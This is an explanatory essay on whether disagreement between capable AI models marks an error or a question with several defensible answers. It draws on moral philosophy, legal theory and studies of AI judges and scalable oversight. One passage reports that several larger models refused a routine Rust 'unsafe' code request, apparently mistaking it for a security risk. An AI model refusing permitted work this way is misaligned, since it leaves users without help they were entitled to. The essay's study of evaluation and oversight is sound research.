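# Disagreement between capable AI systems: telling underdetermined questions from errors

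## What it can mean that two strong models disagree

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them moral, legal and policy questions, and two of the strongest models sometimes give opposite answers to the same one. One of the two may have made an error, meaning it gave an answer that the facts, the logic or the governing norms rule out. The question may also be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence, norms or text meant to settle it leave more than one answer defensible, though not every answer. The person evaluating the models has to decide whether the disagreement reflects an error or an underdetermined question.

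In the footbridge problem from moral philosophy, a runaway trolley is heading toward five workers, and you must decide whether to stop it by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put this and 99 other scenarios to five models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered that pushing is not permissible, because it is wrong to kill an innocent person as a means to saving others. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B also answered that it is not permissible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered that it is permissible, because the best choice brings the greatest net benefit to the greatest number. But all five agreed that in the milder version, it is permissible to pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker stands.

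The split was no oddity. On 21 of the 100 scenarios at least one model departed from the rest, and on those 21 an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. (A four-to-one vote leaves six agreeing pairs, a three-to-two vote four.)

### Seven explanations

Gemini disagreed with the other four models on the footbridge dilemma, but that does not make it wrong. The disagreement could have seven causes, several of which can apply at once: random variation between runs, different readings of the question, different factual beliefs, a mistake of reasoning, different trained values, evidential underdetermination, and normative indeterminacy.

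Two models can disagree by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models of the time 500 hard legal questions, 20 times each. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between runs on 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions. Madur asked each question three times and took the majority answer. For any one model and setting, the three runs split on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, but that is enough to account for some of the 21 disputes. A model that answers "not permissible" in 80% of its runs will still produce a majority for "permissible" in about 10% of batches of three. There is some evidence that Gemini's disagreements are not due to chance. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*,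 had ten models rate the options in a different set of moral dilemmas, varying the scale and the wording, and Gemini 3 Flash consistently ordered the options differently from the other models.

When a question is ambiguous, two models can give different answers that are both correct, because each answers a different reading. The footbridge scenario asks whether you *should* push, but Madur sorts the answers into permissible and not permissible. An act can be permissible without being a duty, so a model that took the question to be about duty could answer no, and one that took it to be about permission could answer yes, without contradicting each other. That is unlikely here, because the reasons the models gave on both sides addressed whether the killing is wrong. In other cases, ambiguity will fully explain the disagreement. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question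 about *The Jungle Book*, a title shared by two films. Only a model that knows both films can recognize the two readings, each with its own correct answer.

A thought experiment stipulates the facts, so models have little room to disagree about them. A model that doubted whether a human body can stop a trolley would have a reason not to push, but this doubt appears in none of the answers Madur prints. There is more room for factual disagreement on policy questions such as inheritance tax, which is also on the list of 21. Two models could care equally about fairness and still disagree about the tax because they hold different beliefs about how it affects saving or public revenue.

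An evaluator can look for mistakes of reasoning by comparing a model's answers to similar cases. GPT-5.5 justified pulling the lever on the principle that, when every option involves harm, one should choose the option that minimizes loss of life. That principle also requires pushing in the footbridge case, but GPT-5.5 said not to push. It had also said that pulling the lever does not use the worker as a means in the same direct way, so it may only have stated its principle too broadly. Gemini's two answers are consistent, but its principle seems to let a surgeon kill one patient for organs that save five, and an evaluator would want to know whether Gemini accepts that too. Some of the 21 disputes may come from hasty answers. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. This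 evidence is weak, since the result would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Reasoning also produced a dissenter on four scenarios where all five models had agreed.

Most people will first explain the disagreement by the models' different trained values, and there is direct evidence that training can produce such differences. Developers write down how their models should behave in a document called a model specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one as a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is used directly in training. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four short constitutions: one based on consequences,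 one on duties and rules, one on virtues, and one that makes the AI subordinate to humans. They then trained copies of a single small model on about 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were answers to risky requests, revised to fit one of the constitutions. The copies took on the moral views of their constitutions. Even when all the risky requests came from one narrow category, such as harassment, the copy trained on the consequentialist version agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

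So training alone can turn one model into two that would probably disagree about the footbridge case. It is harder to say whether training caused Gemini and Claude to disagree. Gemini labeled about 59% of its judgments utilitarian, and GPT-5.5 leaned furthest toward duty-based labels, but Madur states that the study cannot trace these leanings to training methods. Even a proven link would not show which model is right, because training can instill a mistaken value as easily as a defensible one. The evaluator has to look at the question itself to tell them apart.

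### A hidden answer and no answer

Evidential underdetermination means that a question has a right answer, but the available evidence does not show what it is. Suppose two cars collide at a crossing, no recording is available, and two equally credible witnesses disagree about who had the green light. One model concludes that the first driver had it, and another concludes that the second did. One of the models is wrong, though both may have reasoned well, and a recording found later would show which.

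Under normative indeterminacy, the norms in force don't single out an answer, even when all the facts are known and nobody reasons badly. An American insurance dispute, *Snell*, comes close. The question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that asking this assumes there is one correct answer. Even if everybody knew how and where the trampoline was installed, the word would still cover it on some accepted meanings and not on others. If nothing else in the law decides between those meanings, there is no fact left to discover. A court can still rule, but it then has to give reasons for its choice.

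Normative indeterminacy can produce opposite answers, neither better than the other, mostly because of the form of the question. Madur's prompt allowed only a yes-or-no verdict. If the norms leave both verdicts open, the one a model gives must depend on something else, which may be training or chance. Two models might even assess a case identically and differ only in which of two acceptable answers they print. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, therefore distinguish the forced choice from the response set, which is all the ratings an assessor considers defensible for an item.

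What an evaluator should do next, and what counts as a good reply, depend on whether a question has an unknown correct answer or no correct answer at all. If the answer is unknown, more evidence helps, and a good model gives a probability that later events can test. If there is no correct answer, more evidence won't help and a probability of being right is meaningless, so a good model would set out the defensible answers and the reasons for each. People easily confuse the two cases. OpenAI writes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". That could mean that no answer is correct, or only that people don't agree on which one is, in which case there may be a correct answer that nobody has managed to demonstrate.

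Which of the two applies to the footbridge case depends on unresolved philosophical disputes. One is whether a body of evidence ever allows more than one rational attitude to a claim. Permissivism holds that it sometimes does, and uniqueness that it never does. The other is whether there is radical disagreement, which would persist between parties who had all the facts and made no mistakes of reasoning.

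### Judges that may know less than the models

Evaluators rarely read every answer themselves and often use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' output against written criteria. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. It receives the company's model specification, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, and returns a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

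A judge of this kind can average out its own random variation, but this doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because judges also disagree with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification, and any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77%. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model under test supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 judged it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both models read the same text but interpreted factual accuracy differently. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to interpretation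 rather than oversight or error.

The evaluator may also be less capable than the models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. One method in this field is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using these protocols in production. When two models disagree, a weaker evaluator may be unable to tell a question on which one has made a subtle mistake from a question on which neither has, so failing to find a mistake is poor evidence that there is none.

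### The evaluator's two mistakes

An evaluator can call a defensible answer an error, or call an error defensible.

The first mistake can harm later models through training. Developers use grades as training signals, which makes a model less likely to give the kind of answer that was graded low. If an evaluator marks Gemini's footbridge verdict as an error when it was defensible, later versions will tend to give the majority's answer, and users may never learn that there was another position to consider. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the general pattern ambiguity collapse, and note that training already pushes models toward a single confident interpretation by penalizing hedging. The mistake can also distort measurement. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual method, which assumes one right label per item, selected a judge that performed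 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several defensible ratings.

Ordinary grading procedures make this mistake more likely. Guo and Wolfe write that when a grade at OpenAI conflicts with a human label, reviewers determine whether the fault lies in the written note, the judge's interpretation or the human label. All three are errors, so the scheme has no category for cases where the specification allows both grades. Such cases are to be expected, since Askell and colleagues concede that Anthropic's own document is probably "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases".

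If an evaluator calls an error defensible, the error stays in the model and users keep encountering it. Among the requests that Zhang and colleagues' models disagreed on most, one asked for a piece of code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. "Unsafe" is a technical term in Rust and the operation is routine, but several of the larger models refused, apparently taking it for a security risk, while smaller ones recognized the request as harmless. An evaluator who attributed this disagreement to different values about caution would be excusing a misunderstanding.

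Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of judge models applied Anthropic's earlier constitutional rules and disagreed on 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. He and colleagues treated the disagreement as inconsistency, to be removed by tightening the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read it as a sign of several reasonable moral positions. Their reading is more plausible for "humanity's benefit", since people who understand the phrase perfectly well also disagree about it. But reading every disagreement this way would be a mistake, as the Rust refusals show. Disagreement alone doesn't settle which reading is right, and which mistake is worse depends on the consequences in each case.

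The evaluator therefore needs a criterion for an open question, which philosophy and legal theory can supply, and a series of checks. The evaluator first repeats and rewords the question to rule out chance and ambiguity, then looks for a mistake in the facts or the reasoning. If none turns up, the evaluator has the models debate and cross-examines them. Statistical tests over many questions can show whether a single answer key fits the models' answers. Where a statute or a model specification governs the matter, the evaluator tests whether its text settles the question. The evaluator reaches a verdict after these checks.

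## What philosophers count as a question without a single right answer

Much of the philosophical work on disagreement starts with questions that have a right answer, and is about how you should respond when someone who is just as good as you at answering them disagrees with you. These cases show when a different answer is evidence of a mistake, and which features of the case make it so.

### When an equal gives a different answer

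In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out each share in her head as $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers differed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired, drunk or less confident than usual tonight. They are epistemic peers, meaning they have the same information and are equally good at handling it. Christensen concludes that the first friend should lose confidence in $43 and treat the two figures as about equally likely.

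The second answer is evidence of a mistake because the bill has only one correct share. At least one friend must be wrong, and their track records give no reason to suspect one more than the other. (Both are wrong if the share is really $44.) The same reasoning applies to less mechanical questions. In Christensen's second case, two meteorologists have the same data, the same training and equally good records, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. He thinks they too should move their estimates toward each other.

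The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes likelihood peers, who are equally likely to judge a question correctly, from conditional peers, who are equally likely to be right if they disagree. You might think Taylor is as likely as you to be right about global warming, but still be 95% sure that she would be wrong if she denied it. Two AI models with equal scores on the same test are conditional peers on average, because each is right as often as the other on the questions where only one of them is right. But this average can hide large differences between subjects, and computing it requires an answer key. The friends can check their sums with a calculator, but nobody has an answer key for the footbridge case, so an evaluator who treats two models as peers on moral questions is extrapolating from other subjects or judging the models by the quality of their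 reasons.

Christensen's advice to the friends is an example of the conciliatory view, that a peer's disagreement should often make you considerably less confident. On the steadfast view, you may keep your confidence. Christensen quotes Richard Foley, who holds that a conflict of opinion can itself defeat the other person's credibility "because, by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Conciliationists object that this begs the question, because if the disagreement casts doubt on your reasoning, you can't use that same reasoning to dismiss the disagreement.

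Conciliation has its own drawback, which Christensen accepts in *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*. Suppose you correctly see that a conclusion follows from three premises you are sure of, and an equally good logician denies that it follows. If you conciliate, you end up doubting something that your own undisputed evidence proves.

If an evaluator shows two models each other's answers, then on the conciliatory view both should become less confident, including the one that was right. On the steadfast view, the model that reasoned correctly may remain as confident as before. So the evaluator can't infer much from which model becomes less confident. Since the evaluator has no calculation of their own to defend, they should start at about even odds between two peers and then check the calculation. Philosophers developed both views for questions with a right answer, so neither helps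 to decide whether a question has one.

### Whether the same evidence can support two answers

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude toward a claim rational. The opposing view, uniqueness, allows only one, whether that is belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a particular degree of confidence. Permissivists point to jurors who disagree after hearing the same testimony, and to paleontologists who have read the same papers and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems harsh to say that someone in every such dispute is irrational.

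Defenders of uniqueness can reply that people in these disputes never have quite the same evidence. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses but have different life experiences. Schoenfield thinks this explains some cases but not all. If small differences in background count as evidence about dinosaurs, a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have more relevant evidence than a paleontologist, which is absurd. The reply is stronger for language models. Two models may get the same prompt, but most of their information about inheritance tax comes from training data, which may differ between them. An evaluator can reduce this difference, but not eliminate it, by putting the main studies into the prompt.

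Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires implausible precision. There would have to be an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that you must see before you may believe that all ravens are black, and no general principle of reasoning seems able to determine that number. Christensen's 2007 paper contains a partial answer: the one rational response to thin evidence may be a range of probabilities. The boundaries of that range may be vague, but this doesn't help the permissivist, because if it is vague whether a confidence of 57% is rational, it doesn't follow that you are permitted to have it.

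The main argument against permissivism is that it makes belief arbitrary. Roger White, whose case Schoenfield discusses, imagines two pills, one that makes you believe a claim and one that makes you disbelieve it. If the evidence permits both attitudes, a pill picked at random will leave you with a permitted belief, just as a careful study of the evidence would. Yet studying the evidence is surely the better way to find the truth, and a permissivist has trouble explaining why.

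Christensen raises a similar worry with more at stake. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One, who gives more weight to simplicity, is 65% confident in diagnosis A, while the other, who gives more weight to fit with the data, is 65% confident in diagnosis B. The treatment for A is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly grant that the colleague's opinion is equally well supported and then prescribe that treatment just because the opposite opinion is their own. Christensen thinks the doctor must either judge that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move toward the colleague's view.

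Schoenfield answers that what you should believe depends partly on your epistemic standards, the ways of weighing evidence that you think lead to the truth. She pictures several dials, one for each acceptable set of standards, instead of one dial pointing in two directions. On this view, you have a good reason to refuse White's pills. A pill that changes only your belief may leave you with one that doesn't meet your standards. A pill that also changes your standards will give you standards that you now consider less reliable. You can't defend your standards without relying on them, but neither can someone who believes in uniqueness.

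This is a reasonable answer for someone who already has a set of standards. It is less useful to an evaluator, and Schoenfield grants that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. If she is right, two models may each be entitled to keep their answers, and the evaluator has no reason to prefer either. The debate is unsettled. Simpson's *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection* argues that Schoenfield's reply fails but that a different appeal to standards succeeds. Schoenfield later suggested, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal.

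Even if permissivism is correct, it concerns whether a belief is rational, not whether the belief is true. Christensen notes that you can learn the temperature from a thermometer without thinking the thermometer is rational. Similarly, if two models have been right equally often on a type of question, their disagreement on such a question is a reason to doubt both answers, however well each model reasoned.

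Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, uses this gap between rationality and truth to argue that permissivism doesn't solve the problem. In his thought experiment, a cruel god summons four political philosophers who hold rival theories: John Rawls, Robert Nozick, Gerald Cohen and Robert Goodin. The god tells them that exactly one theory is true and that all four have reasoned faultlessly. Each must then bet the lives of a quarter of humanity on whether his own theory is true. If all four trust their own standards and bet on their own theories, three quarters of humanity die, whereas only one quarter die if all four bet against their own theories.

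The same problem appears when the disagreement is put in terms of probabilities. Suppose Rawls is only 52% confident in his theory and divides the remaining 48% equally among the other three. Each rival then gets 16%, so he must think he is more than three times as likely to be right as any one of them, even though he grants that they reasoned as well as he did. Walker admits that the argument is weaker when there are only two sides, since Rawls would then put himself at 52% and his one opponent at 48%. The argument is therefore weaker for two models that split on a yes-or-no question than for four models that each recommend a different tax policy.

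Walker also shows why degrees of confidence matter. Two hikers who have missed an election might each be 51% sure that a different candidate won. Many permissivists would accept that both are rational, even though their confidences add up to 102%. If both were highly confident, the total could be 170%, which is much harder to accept. A yes-or-no prompt hides this difference, because models at 51% and 49% will look as opposed as models at 95% and 5%. An evaluator should therefore ask for probabilities before deciding how serious a disagreement is.

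If uniqueness is true and two models really have the same evidence, at least one of two conflicting verdicts reflects a failure of reasoning, and it makes sense to look for it. If permissivism is true, there may be no such failure, as with the two witnesses at the traffic light. But one model can still be wrong, just as one witness can be wrong about the light. To show that neither model is wrong, the evaluator needs a reason to think the question has no single right answer.

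### Four proposed grounds

One such reason is that moral words are vague, meaning they have borderline cases. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a zygote that grows into a child in an incubator. At some stage we come to think that its life matters more than a cat's, but it is hard to believe that this becomes true in one particular millisecond. On a semantic account of vagueness, our use of moral words doesn't determine where the line falls, while on a metaphysical account the world itself doesn't determine it. On both accounts, borderline cases are examples of normative indeterminacy. On an epistemic account, there is an exact line that we can't discover, so a borderline question has a right answer and is an example of evidential underdetermination instead.

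The semantic account suits some questions better than others. Evidence about how people use the word "landscaping" was relevant to the trampoline dispute. Dougherty discusses somebody who is unsure whether an act is wrong and hears from a linguistic anthropologist that, by local convention, the word "wrong" covers it. Learning this hardly seems to settle what the person should do.

When two models give opposite answers in a borderline case, neither is right. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch 2008) shows that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who insist that it is and people who insist that it isn't are all mistaken, because both claim that the matter is settled. Good judges should be able to recognize a borderline case. As Dougherty points out, we don't argue for long about whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten, because we soon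 agree that it is borderline. So when two models flatly contradict each other on such a question, both have overstated their case, unless the prompt forced them to choose, as Madur's did. The evaluator can find out whether the models overstated their case or were forced to choose by asking again and allowing "borderline" as an answer.

Another proposed ground is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Suppose a city can afford either a library or a park, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding a bench to the park would make it the better choice, but it may well not. John Broome explains such cases as vagueness in the word "better", so the claim that the library is better is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Ruth Chang holds that the claim is false because the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better,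 worse and equal. On both views, one model can recommend the library and another the park without either making an error, but an answer that calls the library better claims more than either view supports.

An evaluator can try the extra bench on a model and see whether its recommendation changes, but the result needs careful reading. Somebody who doesn't know which option is better will also ignore a bench, and uncertainty about the answer is different from indeterminacy, as Ronald Dworkin insisted in legal theory. Advice also differs from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a doctor who, as far as anyone can tell, faces a tie between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgment about which is best, but she can't suspend treatment, since waiting is itself a choice. (How one should act under indeterminacy is a problem of its own, on which Robert Williams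 has worked.)

A third idea, associated with Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, is faultless disagreement, in which one person affirms a claim, another denies it, and neither is at fault. Taste is the usual example. It is hard to explain how both people can be faultless and still disagree. If "meat-eating is wrong" only meant "I disapprove of meat-eating", then when Jane said it and Eric denied it, they would only be reporting different attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), one kind of relativist avoids this by holding that Jane affirms the same claim that Eric denies, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

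An evaluator of two models is also an assessor. By any one set of standards, at most one of Jane and Eric is right, so under this form of relativism the evaluator can't mark both answers true, and has to say whose standards the marks reflect. It would also be a mistake to assume this relativism for every moral question, because most people who argue about killing don't think they are arguing about something like taste.

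Rawls's burdens of judgment, often mentioned alongside these grounds, are reasons why reasonable people go on disagreeing. Those listed in *Political Liberalism* (1993) include complex and conflicting evidence, differences in how people weigh the same considerations, the vagueness of moral and political concepts, the influence of a person's whole experience of life on their judgments, and the serious considerations often found on both sides of hard cases. None of this implies that there is no truth to find, and Enoch notes that Rawls explicitly denied that skeptical or relativist conclusions about morality follow from disagreement. The burdens give an evaluator a reason not to call a model unreasonable just because it reached the other answer, even though that answer may be false.

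### Disagreement that would survive all the facts

These grounds depend on controversial theories about moral language and value. One could instead ask whether the disagreement itself is radical, meaning that better information and reasoning would not end it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much-discussed candidate. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white Americans in the South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honor that permits harsh responses to minor insults, and traced that culture to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. The philosopher John Doris and his coauthors argue that neither Northerners nor Southerners need be missing any facts when they disagree about whether such responses are permissible.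 They tentatively conclude that the disagreement might well survive ideal conditions.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can explain such disagreements in several ways without giving up the idea of a single right answer. Some disagreements are only apparent. If polygamy is acceptable in one society's conditions but not in another's, the two societies can judge it differently and both be right. Other disagreements come from differing beliefs about non-moral facts, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Still others come from bias, lack of imagination or too little reflection. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning has a short history, so we shouldn't be surprised that it hasn't yet produced agreement.

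Enoch, himself a realist, thinks it very unlikely that factual differences explain all moral disagreement. Teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain wouldn't turn him into a supporter of human rights. Enoch thinks self-interest explains more. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is easy to see why most people disagree, because agreeing would be so costly.

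This explanation applies to language models only indirectly. A chatbot pays no inheritance tax and has no savings to give away, but it could pick up views that serve the people who wrote its training data or a developer with something to gain. Evaluators still can't attribute a model's answer to self-interest as readily as a person's, and should rely more on checking the model's factual beliefs and reasoning.

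The test of radical disagreement has a serious weakness because there is no agreed list of what counts as a shortcoming. David Brink includes a lack of systematic reflection, by which he means reflective equilibrium, where you adjust your principles and your judgments about cases until they fit together. But philosophers describe this method only vaguely, and some reject it. They also disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or helps it. If one model opposes pushing the stranger because of something like human revulsion at the act, some philosophers would call that a flaw and others insight.

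Enoch argues that the problem lies in the definition of a shortcoming as well as the list. If only inconsistency counts as a shortcoming, radical disagreement is easy to find but proves little, because people can also hold consistent but crazy views about physics. If every false belief counts, we can say that two people who contradict each other are both free of shortcomings only by assuming in advance that neither is wrong.

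Enoch gives the example of two careful reasoners, Joan and John, who get different results from the same long calculation. Even if you watch them and see no slip, you conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, because you already believe that the calculation has one result. Enoch thinks that a realist may reason in the same way about two people who disagree over criminalizing drugs, and may infer a hidden shortcoming from the disagreement alone. Someone who isn't already a realist can't make that inference. Enoch concedes that for someone with no prior view, a disagreement in which neither side seems to have a shortcoming is some evidence against realism.

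The same holds for an evaluator who has searched two models' answers and found no mistake. How strongly this suggests that there is none depends on how likely a mistake was beforehand and how good the search was. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking a mistake is 50% likely, would find a real one seven times in ten, and never reports one that isn't there. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a mistake to about 23%. If the evaluator would find only two mistakes in ten, which is realistic when the models are more capable than the evaluator, the probability falls only to about 44%. For a calculation like Joan and John's, where the evaluator might start at 95%, even the better search leaves the probability at about 85%.

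Evaluators can't take the starting figure for moral questions in general from philosophy, because realists and their opponents would choose very different ones. They have to estimate it for each question, based on how much of the question depends on facts and logic and how much on vague words or competing values. Writing down what will count as a shortcoming before reading the models' answers also helps. Otherwise an evaluator can too easily extend the list until it covers the model whose answer they dislike.

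## How legal theory separates hard questions from open ones

Judges have to rule even when able lawyers disagree about what the law requires, so legal theorists have long argued over whether a hard case still has a right answer. Some think it nearly always does, and that the judge's job is to find it. Others think the law sometimes leaves the judge a choice. An evaluator with two conflicting answers also needs to distinguish a hard question from an open one.

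### Which results fit the law

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, compares all the orders a judge could imaginably issue in a lawsuit, even ridiculous ones, with the results that a judge can square with the constitution, statutes and earlier decisions taken together. The law is determinate in a case if exactly one result fits these materials, underdeterminate if several but not all results fit, and indeterminate if every imaginable result fits. Underdeterminacy is the legal counterpart of an underdetermined question. Solum calls a case hard when the results that fit include a win for each side.

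Solum was answering scholars in the critical legal studies movement, some of whom held that a judge can justify any result in any case. One of them, Girardeau Spann, discussed the constitutional rule that the president must be at least 35. If the principle behind the rule is that presidents should be mature, a court could perhaps let a precocious 34-year-old take office. Solum replied that even then, the court couldn't let a very immature eleven-year-old take office, so Spann had shown at most that the rule allows more results than it appears to. Other cases are completely determinate. For example, the writer Gore Vidal could not win a slander suit over the first paragraph of Solum's article, because it contains nothing against him.

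Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, argues that Solum puts far too much weight on the difference between underdeterminate and indeterminate law. People who worry about the legitimacy of judges' power have reason to worry as soon as the law permits two results, and Solum concedes that it does in many actual cases. Leiter also objects that examples like the slander suit reveal little about the disputes that reach court, because nobody would bring such a case.

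The complaint is strongest for yes-or-no questions. When only two verdicts are possible, either one is acceptable or both are, which leaves no room for Solum's middle category. There is room for it again if the reasons count as part of the answer. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* counts them, because it includes the content of a court's opinion in the outcome. Both verdicts on the footbridge case may be defensible, but a model that permits pushing because the stranger looks poor has still made an error, so an evaluator who accepts both verdicts also has to grade the reasons.

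### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why rules leave choices open, in a lecture published in 1958 and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. General words such as "vehicle" have a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones, a feature Hart called open texture.

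Better drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. A council that was thinking only of real cars never weighed the quiet of the park against children's enjoyment of toy cars. Hart concluded that a judge who gets the toy-car case has to make that choice. This judicial discretion is limited, since the judge still can't let real cars into the park.

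The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected that the meaning of a word doesn't settle even the core cases. If veterans mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, few people would think the rule forbids it, even though the truck is a vehicle. You have to know what the rule is for. Purpose may also settle some of Hart's doubtful cases, because a ban meant to keep out exhaust fumes gives no reason to stop a bicycle. So when two models disagree about a vague word, as they might about "landscaping" in the trampoline dispute, the evaluator should check the text's purpose and the rules for interpreting it before calling the question open.

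### Dworkin on the claim that there is no right answer

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, goes much further than Fuller. He imagines a statute providing that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about it. Many people would say that there is no right answer, but Dworkin thinks that this is itself a substantial claim and that the usual arguments for it fail.

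One of them appeals to vagueness. Dworkin accepts for the sake of argument that "sacrilegious" is vague, but denies that this makes it indeterminate whether the contract is valid, because lawyers also have rules about the effect of vague words. One such rule might be that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its wording indisputably covers. Under that rule, Tom's contract would be valid. Dworkin doesn't recommend the rule and uses it only to show that a vague text can have a definite legal effect.

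Dworkin suspects that most people rely on a different argument, that there can be no right answer when reasonable lawyers disagree and neither side can prove its case. This assumes that a claim can be true only if its defenders can prove it to any rational person who knows the physical facts and what people did and thought. To cast doubt on this, he describes a group of scholars who discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were real. They wonder whether David had an affair with his school friend Steerforth, which Dickens neither states nor denies. If the group accepts only what Dickens wrote or implied, the question has no answer. But the group could also count a claim as true when it explains David's behavior in the book better than its denial does. Its members could then have good reasons for one answer without being able to prove it.

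Even under this looser rule, some questions would have no answer. Nothing in the novel makes it more or less likely that David had type-A blood, so the scholars should say neither that he did nor that he didn't. This gives them a specific reason to say the question has no answer, beyond their failure to agree.

As Tormin explains in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, Dworkin later made this a general point about the burden of argument. Someone who can't decide whether abortion is wrong needs no further argument for being uncertain, but someone who says that neither answer is correct has taken a third position and must defend it. Uncertainty is therefore the default. Tormin objects that Dworkin demands more from those who believe in indeterminacy than from those who believe in a right answer. An evaluator can meet this objection by asking both sides for reasons. An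 evaluator who looks for a mistake and finds none is entitled to be uncertain about which model is right, and about whether either is.

Legal positivists, who hold that law exists only because of human acts such as commands, enactments or accepted customs, seem to have the argument Dworkin asks for. If no lawmaker ever did anything about Sunday contracts, nothing makes it true either that Tom's contract is valid or that it is invalid. Dworkin replies by supposing that the contract is valid if and only if lawmakers have acted to make it so. If they haven't, it is false that the contract is valid, so it is invalid and the question has an answer. To avoid this, positivists must add that a legal claim is false only when lawmakers have acted against it. That amounts to the strict version of the Copperfield game, and whether a country's lawyers follow such strict rules is a question of fact about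 that country.

This answer is good, but it leaves positivists considerable room to argue that some legal questions have no right answer. A study of legal practice might find areas where lawyers do treat the law's silence as leaving a question open. Dworkin believes that questions without a right answer are extremely rare in the United States and Britain, because two theories of the law will almost never fit such a large body of settled rules equally well. If they ever do, he thinks the morally better one wins. A moral skeptic would reject that tiebreaker. Leiter adds that the more moral reasoning one counts as part of the law, the more contestable any supposedly correct result becomes. Dworkin grants that he hasn't ruled out a good philosophical argument for indeterminacy.

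### Whether the law ever runs out

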